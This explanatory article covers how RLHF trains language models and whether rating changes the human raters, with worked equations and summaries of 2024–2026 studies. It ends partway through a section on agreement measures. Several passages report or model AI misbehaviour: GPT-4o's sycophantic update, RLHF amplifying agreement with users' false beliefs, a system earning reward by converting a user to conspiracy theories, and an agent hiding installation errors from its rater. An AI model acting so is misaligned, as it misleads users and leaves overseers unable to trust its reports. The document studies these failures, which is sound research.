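# Human feedback in language model training and its effects on the people who give it

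## How people's ratings train a language model, and how rating could change the rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People called raters compare or grade the model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some raters are contractors paid by the hour, and others are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button under a reply.

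The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games by having people choose between clips of play. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

Research on RLHF is mostly about how ratings change the model, but rating may also change the rater. Someone who grades answers for months is reading the output of a model shaped by earlier grades, and may slowly come to judge answers by the standards it was trained on. People who get used to approving answers quickly may also become less able to write their own. How much either change matters for AI training depends on how a change in a person could affect a model.

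### From example answers to a trained model

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge quantity of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Tülu 3, gives an example in his online textbook, the RLHF Book. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gives the right name, then continues with state governors, gambling regulations and a description of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further from a Llama 3.1 model, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

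The classic method for that further training comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into a series of models called InstructGPT. OpenAI later said that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

OpenAI started by having about 40 contractors write good responses to prompts. It hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Some prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the others. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate the responses, using about 13,000 prompts.

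Contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs from best to worst for each prompt in a further set of about 33,000. Ranking collects data efficiently because a ranking of four outputs contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair gives one preference label, a record of which of the two outputs the rater judged better. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that every output being compared may be wrong and that the model can still learn from the comparison.

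The researchers then built the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which turns its internal state into words, with one that outputs a single number. They trained the model until preferred answers tended to score higher than rejected ones.

In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person judged the answers, so the raters' standard affected this stage only through what the reward model had learned.

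Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

### The arithmetic of one comparison

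The reward model rests on an older statistical model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every item a hidden positive strength and sets the probability that a judge picks A over B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If strengths take the form e^r, where r is a score that can be any number, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

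The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, applied to r_A − r_B. Training then minimises a loss, a number that is small when the reward model gave a high probability to what the rater in fact chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chooses B, whose predicted probability was only 0.31, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Choosing B also changes the scores more, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.69, compared with 0.31 for A.

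Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scale so that their contractors' example answers averaged zero.

If 69 of every 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss is lowest when the reward model scores A 0.8 higher than B. If raters' taste shifts until only 60 in 100 prefer A, the best gap falls to 0.41. At 40 in 100 the gap becomes negative, and training starts to reward answers like B. Because the formula has no term for who rated the answers or when, training the reward model treats any change in raters' standards as information about the answers.

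### Why the model must stay near its starting point

A reward model only approximates people's judgement. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, says that as training raises the reward score, real quality usually improves for a while and then gets worse, because the language model starts to exploit features that the reward model overvalues. Anthropic researchers saw a version of this in 2022, when they split preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score well on one of them, and after about 150,000 training samples, its gains stopped carrying over to the other.

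Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the model as it stood before this stage. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. It is the average, over answers π gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. The number β sets the penalty for this difference, so a larger β keeps π closer to π_ref, even where moving further away would raise the score.

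The value of β matters to anyone worried about changes in raters, because a small β can turn a modest change in their preferences into a large change in the model's behavior. Training to the optimum of this formula, which does not happen in practice, would multiply the odds of A against B by e raised to the power of the score gap divided by β. With β at 0.2, the multiplier is about 55 for the worked pair's gap of 0.8. It is about 8 when the gap is 0.41, after raters' preference for A falls from 69 in 100 to 60 in 100.

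Some developers instead use methods such as direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference labels. Both approaches make the model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that raters preferred.

Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can repeat comparison and optimisation by collecting new comparisons on the current best model, fitting a new reward model to them and training again. Most comparisons in their own study, though, came from models that had learned only from example answers. Repetition has since become normal. Lambert reports a working assumption in the field that preference data is best when it comes from the model in training or a closely related one. He says a typical vendor contract delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and Meta collected data for its Llama 2 models in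 14 stages. A rater who stays for the later batches is judging a model that the earlier batches helped to train.

### Who gives the feedback in 2026

Contractors still do much of this rating. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the replies. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian account of the project, a reviewer reads the user's prompt, summarises the user's request in one sentence and compares four replies. The reviewer notes at least three points on which the replies meet or miss the behaviour OpenAI expects, scores each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the choice in writing.

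Much of the reviewers' work concerns the model's manner, and they look for flattery, excess emojis and claims to human experience. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that they flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy.

Other projects are larger. Some OpenAI assignments can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document described in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Google has relied on thousands of raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic to judge its Gemini chatbot and its AI summaries of search results, according to Guardian reporting quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

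Professionals do a growing part of the work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier that place coders, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists with AI companies to write difficult prompts and grade the outputs. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals are active on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026).

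Users are by far the largest group of potential raters. A chatbot may show them two replies and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single reply. Lambert also raises the possibility of learning from actions that users don't intend as feedback, such as regenerating an answer or closing the tab. Some companies use these signals only to compare models, not to train them.

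Training on users' ratings can change a model quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It began withdrawing the update three days after release. The company's assessment was early and covered several changes made at once, so it does not establish that the ratings alone were the cause.

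### Rubrics, AI judges and automatic checks

People's judgements now drive a smaller part of training than they did in 2022. For mathematics and much of programming, a program can check whether an answer is right or whether code runs, and the model learns from that result without a rater. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to the RLHF Book, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, went through a long stage of this training near the start. Reward models built on preferences were used only at the end, along with more checkable problems, to refine the model.

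The sources of example answers have changed too. OpenAI's contractors wrote them by hand, while the Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million, mostly synthetic, from a mix that includes GPT-4o and Llama models. OpenAI says its example answers now come from humans or existing models. AI systems also supply preference labels in place of people. Lambert thinks nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

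Many other tasks, such as financial analysis and writing advertising copy, have answers that no program can check. *JudgmentBench (2026)* names preference labels and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for these tasks. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer to a particular task. According to the 凤凰网 feature, rubrics spread because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough to be useful, while progress in programming, which has automatic tests, continued. AI companies responded by paying professionals to write something like those tests for other kinds of work.

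*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows how to turn a rubric into a reward for image tasks. An AI judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 three times, and the median is kept. The reward is the sum of these median scores, each multiplied by its criterion's weight. For example, if three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the reward is 4 out of a possible 6.

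In this arrangement, human judgement enters only when the expert writes the criteria, which the AI judge then applies to any number of answers. A later change in the expert's taste would affect only new rubrics. People also score with rubrics by hand, so a reader can't tell from the word "rubric" alone whether a person or a model did the scoring.

### Judging, accepting and producing

Three activities run together in talk about "human feedback", and they ask different things of a person.

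| Activity | What the person does | What results | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging | Compares or grades answers, usually to someone else's question | A label or a mark | A Project Lily reviewer scoring four replies |
| Accepting | Takes an answer for their own use, with or without checking it | A finished task | An employee pasting a chatbot's summary into an email |
| Producing | Makes the answer | The answer itself | An InstructGPT contractor writing an example response |

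Reviewers can judge slowly and attentively, and having to justify a mark in writing gives them a reason to look closely. But they do not need the answer themselves. Ouyang and colleagues named this as a weakness of their own data, because the labellers had not written the customers' prompts and had to guess what the customers meant. A person who accepts an answer knows what they wanted and faces the consequences if it is wrong, but nothing obliges them to check it. Quick approval, which means accepting an output with little or no checking, causes the most concern.

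In practice, feedback work mixes writing, judging and accepting answers. One contractor in the 凤凰网 feature, under the pseudonym Katya, spent her first days for Mercor writing ideal answers and the criteria that defined them. That project ended abruptly, and within days she was grading chatbot conversations with real users. A user who presses thumbs-up accepts and judges an answer at the same time. A contractor who breaks the rules by having a chatbot do the rating is accepting the chatbot's output, although the rating is recorded as a judgement.

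Most studies cover only one of these activities. An experiment in which people accept AI answers and then work alone measures effects on users. Its results may not apply to a contractor who compares answers all day, because the contractor was never trying to solve the problem. Similarly, a study of how raters' marks shift over time does not show whether those raters still write as well as they did before.

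### Four links from rating to the rater and back

In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) express the general worry that humans build and train language models "and are subsequently taught and trained by them." Their argument is theoretical, based on the study of rhetoric and not on an experiment, and they don't spell out its steps. Four separate claims must all hold for the whole worry to be right.

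1. Judging changes the judge's standard.
2. The changed standard enters the labels and, through them, the next model.
3. Quick approval weakens unaided performance, meaning how well a person does a task without AI help.
4. People who have become worse at solving problems also judge answers worse.

The claim that rating changes the rater concerns rater drift, in which a rater's standard shifts in one direction over time. Drift differs from ordinary inconsistency, where a rater is a little harsher one day and a little kinder the next. Several mechanisms could produce drift. A rater who sees thousands of answers in one style may come to treat that style as normal. Anchoring, in which a suggestion seen beforehand influences the judgement that follows, may affect each item separately. A rater may also form a feedback habit that continues after the reason for it has gone, such as rewarding long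 answers because an earlier project asked for them.

When raters' labels shift over several months, the raters may be following new instructions while their own standards stay the same. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A Project Lily reviewer says the guidelines there keep changing.

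RLHF is designed to carry raters' standards into the model, so it is already clear how labels shape the next model. It is uncertain how much of a change in those standards reaches the model. If raters err independently, their errors largely cancel when the reward model fits thousands of labels at once, but a shift that most raters share does not cancel. The InstructGPT results are tentative evidence that reward models learn mainly what raters have in common. The reward models predicted preferences with 72.4% accuracy for raters whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% for other raters.

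Several things limit the damage a shared shift could do. Automatic checks don't depend on taste, and companies throw out batches of labels they consider poor. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how much each round of training changes it, though small steps in one direction can still add up if developers start each round from the newest model. The GPT-4o episode shows that a change in the feedback signal can reach hundreds of millions of people within one update. It does not show that the users' standards had changed first, since they may always have liked agreement.

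The claim about quick approval concerns people accepting AI output, and its evidence will come mostly from users, students and office workers. It covers two different problems. One is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The other is never learning the skill, which has much the same result. For example, a student may never learn to write an argument because a chatbot always supplied one. Lodoen and Orchard worry about the eventual atrophy of students' ability to put ideas in their own words, which could mean either. Either problem can affect training only if it happens to people whose judgements developers use. Users who press the feedback buttons meet that condition. Professional raters meet it only if they also rely on AI in their own work, or if rating itself turns into quick approval.

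The least obvious of the four is whether people who are worse at solving problems are also worse at judging answers. Lambert writes that one of the core intuitions behind preference data is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. If that holds, raters could lose much of their own ability before their labels suffered, especially on a project like Lily, where so much of the marking concerns tone. Hiring practice suggests otherwise. According to Lodoen and Orchard, Anthropic's researchers chose raters who wrote well, on the hypothesis that they would be better judges of which answers were helpful and harmless. Mercor advertises the expertise of its people. Both positions may be right, but for different tasks. Anyone can see that a reply is rude, but spotting the flawed step in a legal argument takes something close to the skill of writing one. Paid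 experts now mostly judge answers of this harder kind.

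## Mathematical models of raters whose judgement changes

In the basic formula for a reward model, each answer has one hidden score, which raters report with some noise. If raters' judgement changes, their underlying score for the same answer can differ from day to day, but training still fits a single score to all their labels. Theoretical models of this problem help to work out how large and widely shared a change would have to be to affect the trained model, and whether collecting more labels would help, though they can't establish that raters do change.

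### One score fitted to several standards

The common way to model differences between raters, according to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is to give each rater a single positive number that multiplies the score gap between two answers. A rater with a high number nearly always picks the higher-scoring answer, and a rater with a number near zero picks almost at random. Each rater's number is the same for every kind of prompt. Because the number is positive, it can describe a careless rater but not one who has come to prefer the lower-scoring answer.

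Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, let the scores themselves depend on the rater's state *s*, meaning the rater's mood, attention and self-control while judging:

$$P_s(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r_A(s) - r_B(s)\big), \qquad \bar{P} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[P_s\right]$$

The training data don't record the rater's state, *s*, so training fits a single pair of scores to P̄, the average probability over all the states in which raters produced labels.

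Suppose fresh raters favour a careful answer over a breezy one by a score gap of +1, and choose it with probability 0.73. Habituated raters, who have read thousands of breezy answers and come to like them, have a gap of −1 and choose the careful answer with probability 0.27. If habituated raters supply 40% of the labels, the careful answer wins 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27, or about 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of about +0.19. The last column below shows how much ideal optimisation would multiply the odds of the careful answer, with the penalty β at 0.2 as in the earlier example.

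| Labels from habituated raters | Careful answer wins | Learned score gap | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | +1.00 | 148 |
| 20% | 64% | +0.57 | 17 |
| 40% | 55% | +0.19 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 45% | −0.19 | 0.4 |

Collecting more labels makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't remove the bias. With 100 labels on this pair, 40% of them from habituated raters, the standard error of the learned gap is about 0.20, so the estimate could easily be negative. With 10,000 labels the standard error falls to 0.02, but the estimate is still centred on +0.19 rather than +1.

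If ordinary variation moves each rater's chance of choosing the careful answer up and down around 0.73, independently of other raters', the average stays at 0.73. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat such variation as extra label noise, whose effect shrinks as labels accumulate. The average stays exactly at 0.73 only if the probabilities themselves are centred there. If a rater's score gap instead swings evenly between 0 and 2, the careful answer wins 69% of the time and the learned gap is 0.80, below the average gap of 1. Such swings weaken a preference but do not reverse it, whereas a shift shared by enough raters can.

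A shift among a minority can matter more when there are three or more answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning combines judgements by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they win across all pairings, when something that affects the labels is missing from the data. Suppose raters in one state supply 60% of the labels and rank three answers A, B, C, while the others rank them B, C, A. If all pairs come up equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, a total of 1.2. B wins 40% against A and all its comparisons with C, a total of 1.4. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B.

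The same paper proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. In its experiments on chatbots, this method detected hidden influences on the preference data. A wide range wouldn't show that raters' judgement had changed, since lasting disagreement between raters would also produce one.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus more on strain than on habituation. They suggest that raters who work for long periods on distressing material may come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. In one of their illustrations, 20% of labels come from raters whose strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. The average rate of choosing that reply rises by 0.2 × 0.15, say from 50% to 53%, and the learned gap rises from 0 to 0.12. With β at 0.2, that would multiply the odds of the comforting reply by about 1.8.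 These inputs are guesses. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and they claim no direct evidence that people who compare model answers have changed in this way.

Raters at one vendor often work under the same rules on similar material, so their labels may be correlated. If 1,000 raters in groups of 200 give one label each, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the average shift but makes it harder to estimate. Common quality checks would not detect the shift, because raters whose judgement has shifted in the same direction still agree with each other, and a reward model that has learned the shift will do well on test labels from the same raters.

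This account describes a mixture of states but not how a rater moves from one to another. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) models feedback that depends on a partly hidden internal state, which changes over time. The next state can depend on more than the present one, so the framework could in principle describe a habit that builds up over months. Researchers would still have to estimate from data how fast such a habit forms.

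### When optimisation amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when the optimisation stage makes a favoured kind of answer more common. They applied the result to sycophancy, but it holds for any feature of an answer.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Under ideal optimisation, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The rate of agreement changes by

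$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{Z}$$

Here p is the rate at which the starting model agrees, each m is the average of e^(r/β) over that group of answers, and Z is the same average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when this average is higher for agreeing answers than for the rest.

The effect of the bias depends heavily on the starting model. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one and β is 0.2, a model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time ends up agreeing 84% of the time, while one that starts at 0.1% ends up at 1.2%. The bias therefore has little effect on a model that reliably corrects the user before this stage.

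When β is large, agreement grows if agreeing answers have the higher mean score. When β is small, a few very high scores can determine whether it grows. If every correcting answer scores 0, 99% of agreeing answers score −0.2, and the other 1% score +2, then agreeing answers score lower on average. But at a β of 0.2, the high-scoring answers get a weight of e^10, about 22,000, and the trained model agrees nearly all the time.

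The scores come from the labels. To measure bias in the labels, Shapira and colleagues take every pair with one agreeing and one correcting answer and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers get the higher mean score exactly when this average is positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower mean score. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in 90% of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, it wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is slightly negative because raters so rarely choose it in the remaining pairs.

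The Bradley-Terry formula generally does not fit a mixture of fresh and habituated raters when there are many answers. Shapira and colleagues handle such cases with a safety margin, requiring the average log-odds to exceed an amount that grows with the reward model's error in predicting the raters' choices.

One experiment used public reward models to test how scores affect behaviour. For each prompt containing a false belief, the reward models scored 64 generated answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. A language model then produced several answers per prompt, and the one with the highest score was kept. Drawing more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. This is good evidence that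 the sign of the gap between the two average scores predicts the direction of change. The experiment didn't vary the raters, so it can't show whether a change in their taste would produce such a gap.

The researchers also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because people may favour replies that match their own mistakes. If so, thumbs-up ratings from users would be riskier training data than labels from independent raters. As a remedy, they propose subtracting just enough reward from answers that agree with the user to keep agreement at its starting rate, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

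### What happens over repeated rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of collecting labels and retraining. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and labelled new answers in each round. The language model tended to exploit errors in the smaller, newly trained reward models less as the rounds went on, and the best results came from training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far.

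That reassuring result depends on a simulated rater whose standard is the same in round four as in round one. If real raters' standards drifted, pooling all the labels would average their old and new standards, as in the mixture of fresh and habituated raters. A reward model trained on only the newest labels would follow the drift. A developer could see the reward model predict labels better in every round while the raters' standards changed.

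Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, do let the person change. They model users with personal AI assistants, but the same structure could describe a rater. V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's estimate of them, and E for the values that would suit present circumstances. A dot means the rate of change over time:

$$\dot{V} = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot{M} = \lambda(V - M)$$

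α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its estimate, w is how fast the person adapts to circumstances, and λ is how fast the assistant updates. If E moves at a steady speed v, the person eventually trails it by v(α + λ)/(λw). With the researchers' default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1 and w is 0.05, the lag is 40v, compared with 20v without the assistant. An assistant that updated five times as fast would cut the lag to 24v.

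The gap between the person and the assistant settles at v/λ, whatever the value of α. A stronger pull makes the person lag further behind events, but the assistant seems no more wrong to them, so they can't detect the extra lag from their disagreements with it.

This model has a serious limitation as an account of rater drift because the assistant's estimate only follows the person, so the loop can slow a change but can't start one. If circumstances don't change, the person and the assistant both settle at E. To model a rater who gradually adopts a chatbot's style, the equations would need another term for a pull towards answers that differ from the rater's own standard.

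### Systems that gain by changing people

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when a system can earn more reward by changing what people want. They extend the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a system that acts in an environment to collect reward. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving between states and a reward for each move. Their Dynamic Reward MDP adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the environment and θ, and the reward for each action depends on θ.

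Their main example concerns Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. Bob at first rates exposure at −100, but one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100. If each rating is counted as he gives it, his ratings total −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over three or more steps, the system therefore gets the highest total by converting him.

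The best policy depends on which of Bob's ratings count. If only his original ratings count, the system leaves him alone. If a developer first measures his preferences after the conversion, the best policy is to keep him converted and convert him again if he recovers. Collecting his preferences again might not fix this, because the converted Bob would ask for more of the same. RLHF carries a similar risk, because new labels from raters whose standard has moved will confirm the moved standard.

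Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose ratings count. Each rule either could reward undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the only acceptable policy was to do nothing. Planning over shorter periods helps in Bob's case but not always. For example, clickbait earns an immediate reward but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it.

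Standard RLHF can be seen as close to a rule that uses the person's final or momentary ratings, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can win a comparison by flattering the rater or sounding authoritative. The standard method is less likely to train a model to change a rater's taste over time, because no person reads the answers during optimisation, so that stage doesn't reward altering what a rater will like later. Raters' tastes could still drift as a side effect. The incentive to change them would be stronger in a system that learned continually from the same person's reactions.

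Some evidence supports the assumption that θ changes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it. The effect is most common when the first preference was weak or uncertain, as it probably is when a rater compares two similar answers. None of the work it cites on this effect followed paid raters over months of labelling.

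### Raters who see only part of the work

Labels can be wrong even when a rater's standard stays the same, because the rater may not see everything the model did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an AI agent that installs software and leaves a log for the rater. The agent can hide error messages, so when the log doesn't mention a package, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. RLHF then trains the agent on the value the rater expects given that guess.

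Some made-up numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose the installation works half the time, and the rater values a success at 1, skipping the package at 0, a visible failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −6. Skipping is the best policy, because attempting the installation is worth −2 on average if failures are visible and −2.5 if they are hidden.

| Policy | True value | Value to a trusting rater | Value to a suspicious rater |
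|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the package | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Attempt it, errors visible | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Attempt it, errors hidden | −2.5 | 0.2 | −2.2 |

The trusting rater thinks that a silent log means a hidden failure 10% of the time, so values it at −0.6. Attempting the installation with errors hidden then looks best to this rater, and RLHF trains the agent to do that. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The suspicious rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%. Visible errors look better than silence to this rater, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that it should have skipped. This is overjustification, which means accepting a worse result to look better.

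They prove that if the policy RLHF favours is worse than the best one, it must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that the rater gives unlimited comparisons. Training that correctly models the rater's guess can help, and it found the best policy in three of four small tests with simulated raters. In the fourth, the labels did not contain enough information to identify what the rater wanted.

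Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with fixed values and no memory. If the rater had memory, their suspicion could also change. After reading hundreds of clean logs, they may lower their estimate that a clean log hides an error from 90% to 10%, and in this example their labels would start to reward hidden errors. Asking the rater what they value in a good installation would not reveal the change.

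### Human ability and AI capability changing together

None of these models includes the rater's own skill. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, model general ability with two variables. X is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and Y is crystallized intelligence, meaning accumulated knowledge and skills. A third variable, Z, is AI capability. With some letters changed to avoid a clash with β, the equations are:

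$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \mu_x + (a_x + \omega_x H)\,X + (c_{xy} + \omega_{xy} H)\,Y$$

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = \mu_y + (a_y + \omega_y H)\,Y + (c_{yx} + \omega_{yx} H)\,X$$

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{dZ}{dt} = Z\left(1 - \frac{Z}{K_0 + \kappa_x X + \kappa_y Y}\right)$$

The μ terms are constant inputs. Both *a* coefficients are negative, so each ability tends to fade without support. Both *c* coefficients are positive, so knowledge and reasoning strengthen each other. Each ω represents how AI would change one of these four effects. H rises from 0 towards 1 as AI capability Z grows relative to a combined human score R, according to the formula H = (Z/R)⁴ / ((Z/R)⁴ + 1). At the researchers' reference point, Z is 54% of R, so H is only 0.08.

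Because ε is small, AI changes much faster than people do. AI's ceiling has one part that depends on human ability and another, K₀, that does not. The researchers chose the coefficients to match an illustrative path from age 20 to 60, in which reasoning (X) falls from 100 to 88 and knowledge (Y) rises from 100 to 105 on the scale used for IQ scores. Without AI, X and Y settle at about those final values.

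Whether ability declines depends on the balance between AI's effects. Suppose AI makes reasoning fade faster, by a proportion n, but also strengthens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, by a proportion p. Both abilities end up lower if p is less than n. If p is between n and 1.89n, knowledge rises but reasoning falls, because the extra knowledge does not yet support reasoning enough to make up the loss. Above 1.89n, both rise. With n at 0.5 and K₀ at 0, the results are:

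| p | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 0.70 | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 1.20 | +2.3 | +12.2 |

These thresholds don't depend on how capable AI becomes, because H cancels out of the calculation. More capable AI makes the changes larger.

In the model, ability can collapse if AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge. When ω_yx is −1.5 times the original coefficient, ability has a stable equilibrium until K₀ reaches about 12, beyond which no equilibrium with positive knowledge exists. As K₀ approaches that value, people recover more slowly from small setbacks, which could in principle serve as a warning.

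If AI's influence disappeared, H would be 0 and the equations would eventually return everyone to the same baseline, including people who had never learned the skill. With the published coefficients, the slowest-closing part of the gap would halve about every 13.5 years. Because recovery is built into the equations, they can't help to decide whether deskilling is permanent, or whether it differs from never having learned.

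Jolakoski and colleagues varied the ω values instead of fitting them to data because they knew of no multi-year record of people using AI. Some settings give implausible results, including one in which ability rises and falls in a 31.5-year cycle and reasoning drops to 8.6 on the IQ scale. The model describes one average person and has no variable for the ability to judge an answer, so it gives little evidence on whether people who get worse at solving problems also get worse at rating answers.

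### The missing measurements

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has directly measured how strongly RLHF raters' labels are correlated. The other numbers these models depend on also seem to have no published estimates from working raters.

| Quantity | What it decides | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels from raters whose standard has moved | Which answer the reward model favours | Dated labels with rater identities |
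| Size of the move | How far the learned score gap changes | The same pairs, shown to the same raters months apart |
| Correlation between raters | How precisely developers can estimate a shift | Comparisons within and between vendors |
| Pull of a model's answers on a rater's standard | Whether each round of training feeds the next | Random assignment of raters to different models' answers |
| What raters assume about work they can't see | Whether labels reward hidden errors | Raters' guesses, checked against full records |
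| AI's effect on reasoning and knowledge | Whether skill declines, and how fast | Repeated tests of unaided performance over several years |

Developers could measure the first two cheaply by mixing a fixed set of old comparisons into each batch, provided they kept the instructions for those comparisons the same throughout. Outsiders mostly can't, because public preference datasets often include timestamps but rarely reliable rater identities, and almost never record what each rater had seen before.

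## Measurements of rater agreement, consistency and skill

To detect a change in raters' standards, researchers have to distinguish it from ordinary variation in the raters' labels. They have measured that variation since 2019, usually by checking whether raters agree with each other and occasionally by checking whether they agree with their own earlier labels.

### Three measures

Suppose two raters mark the same 100 answers as harmful or harmless. Each marks 10 as harmful, but only 4 answers are marked harmful by both. They agree on these 4 and on the 84 that both mark as harmless, so their inter-rater agreement is 88%.

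Two people who each marked 10 answers at random would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the raters covered:

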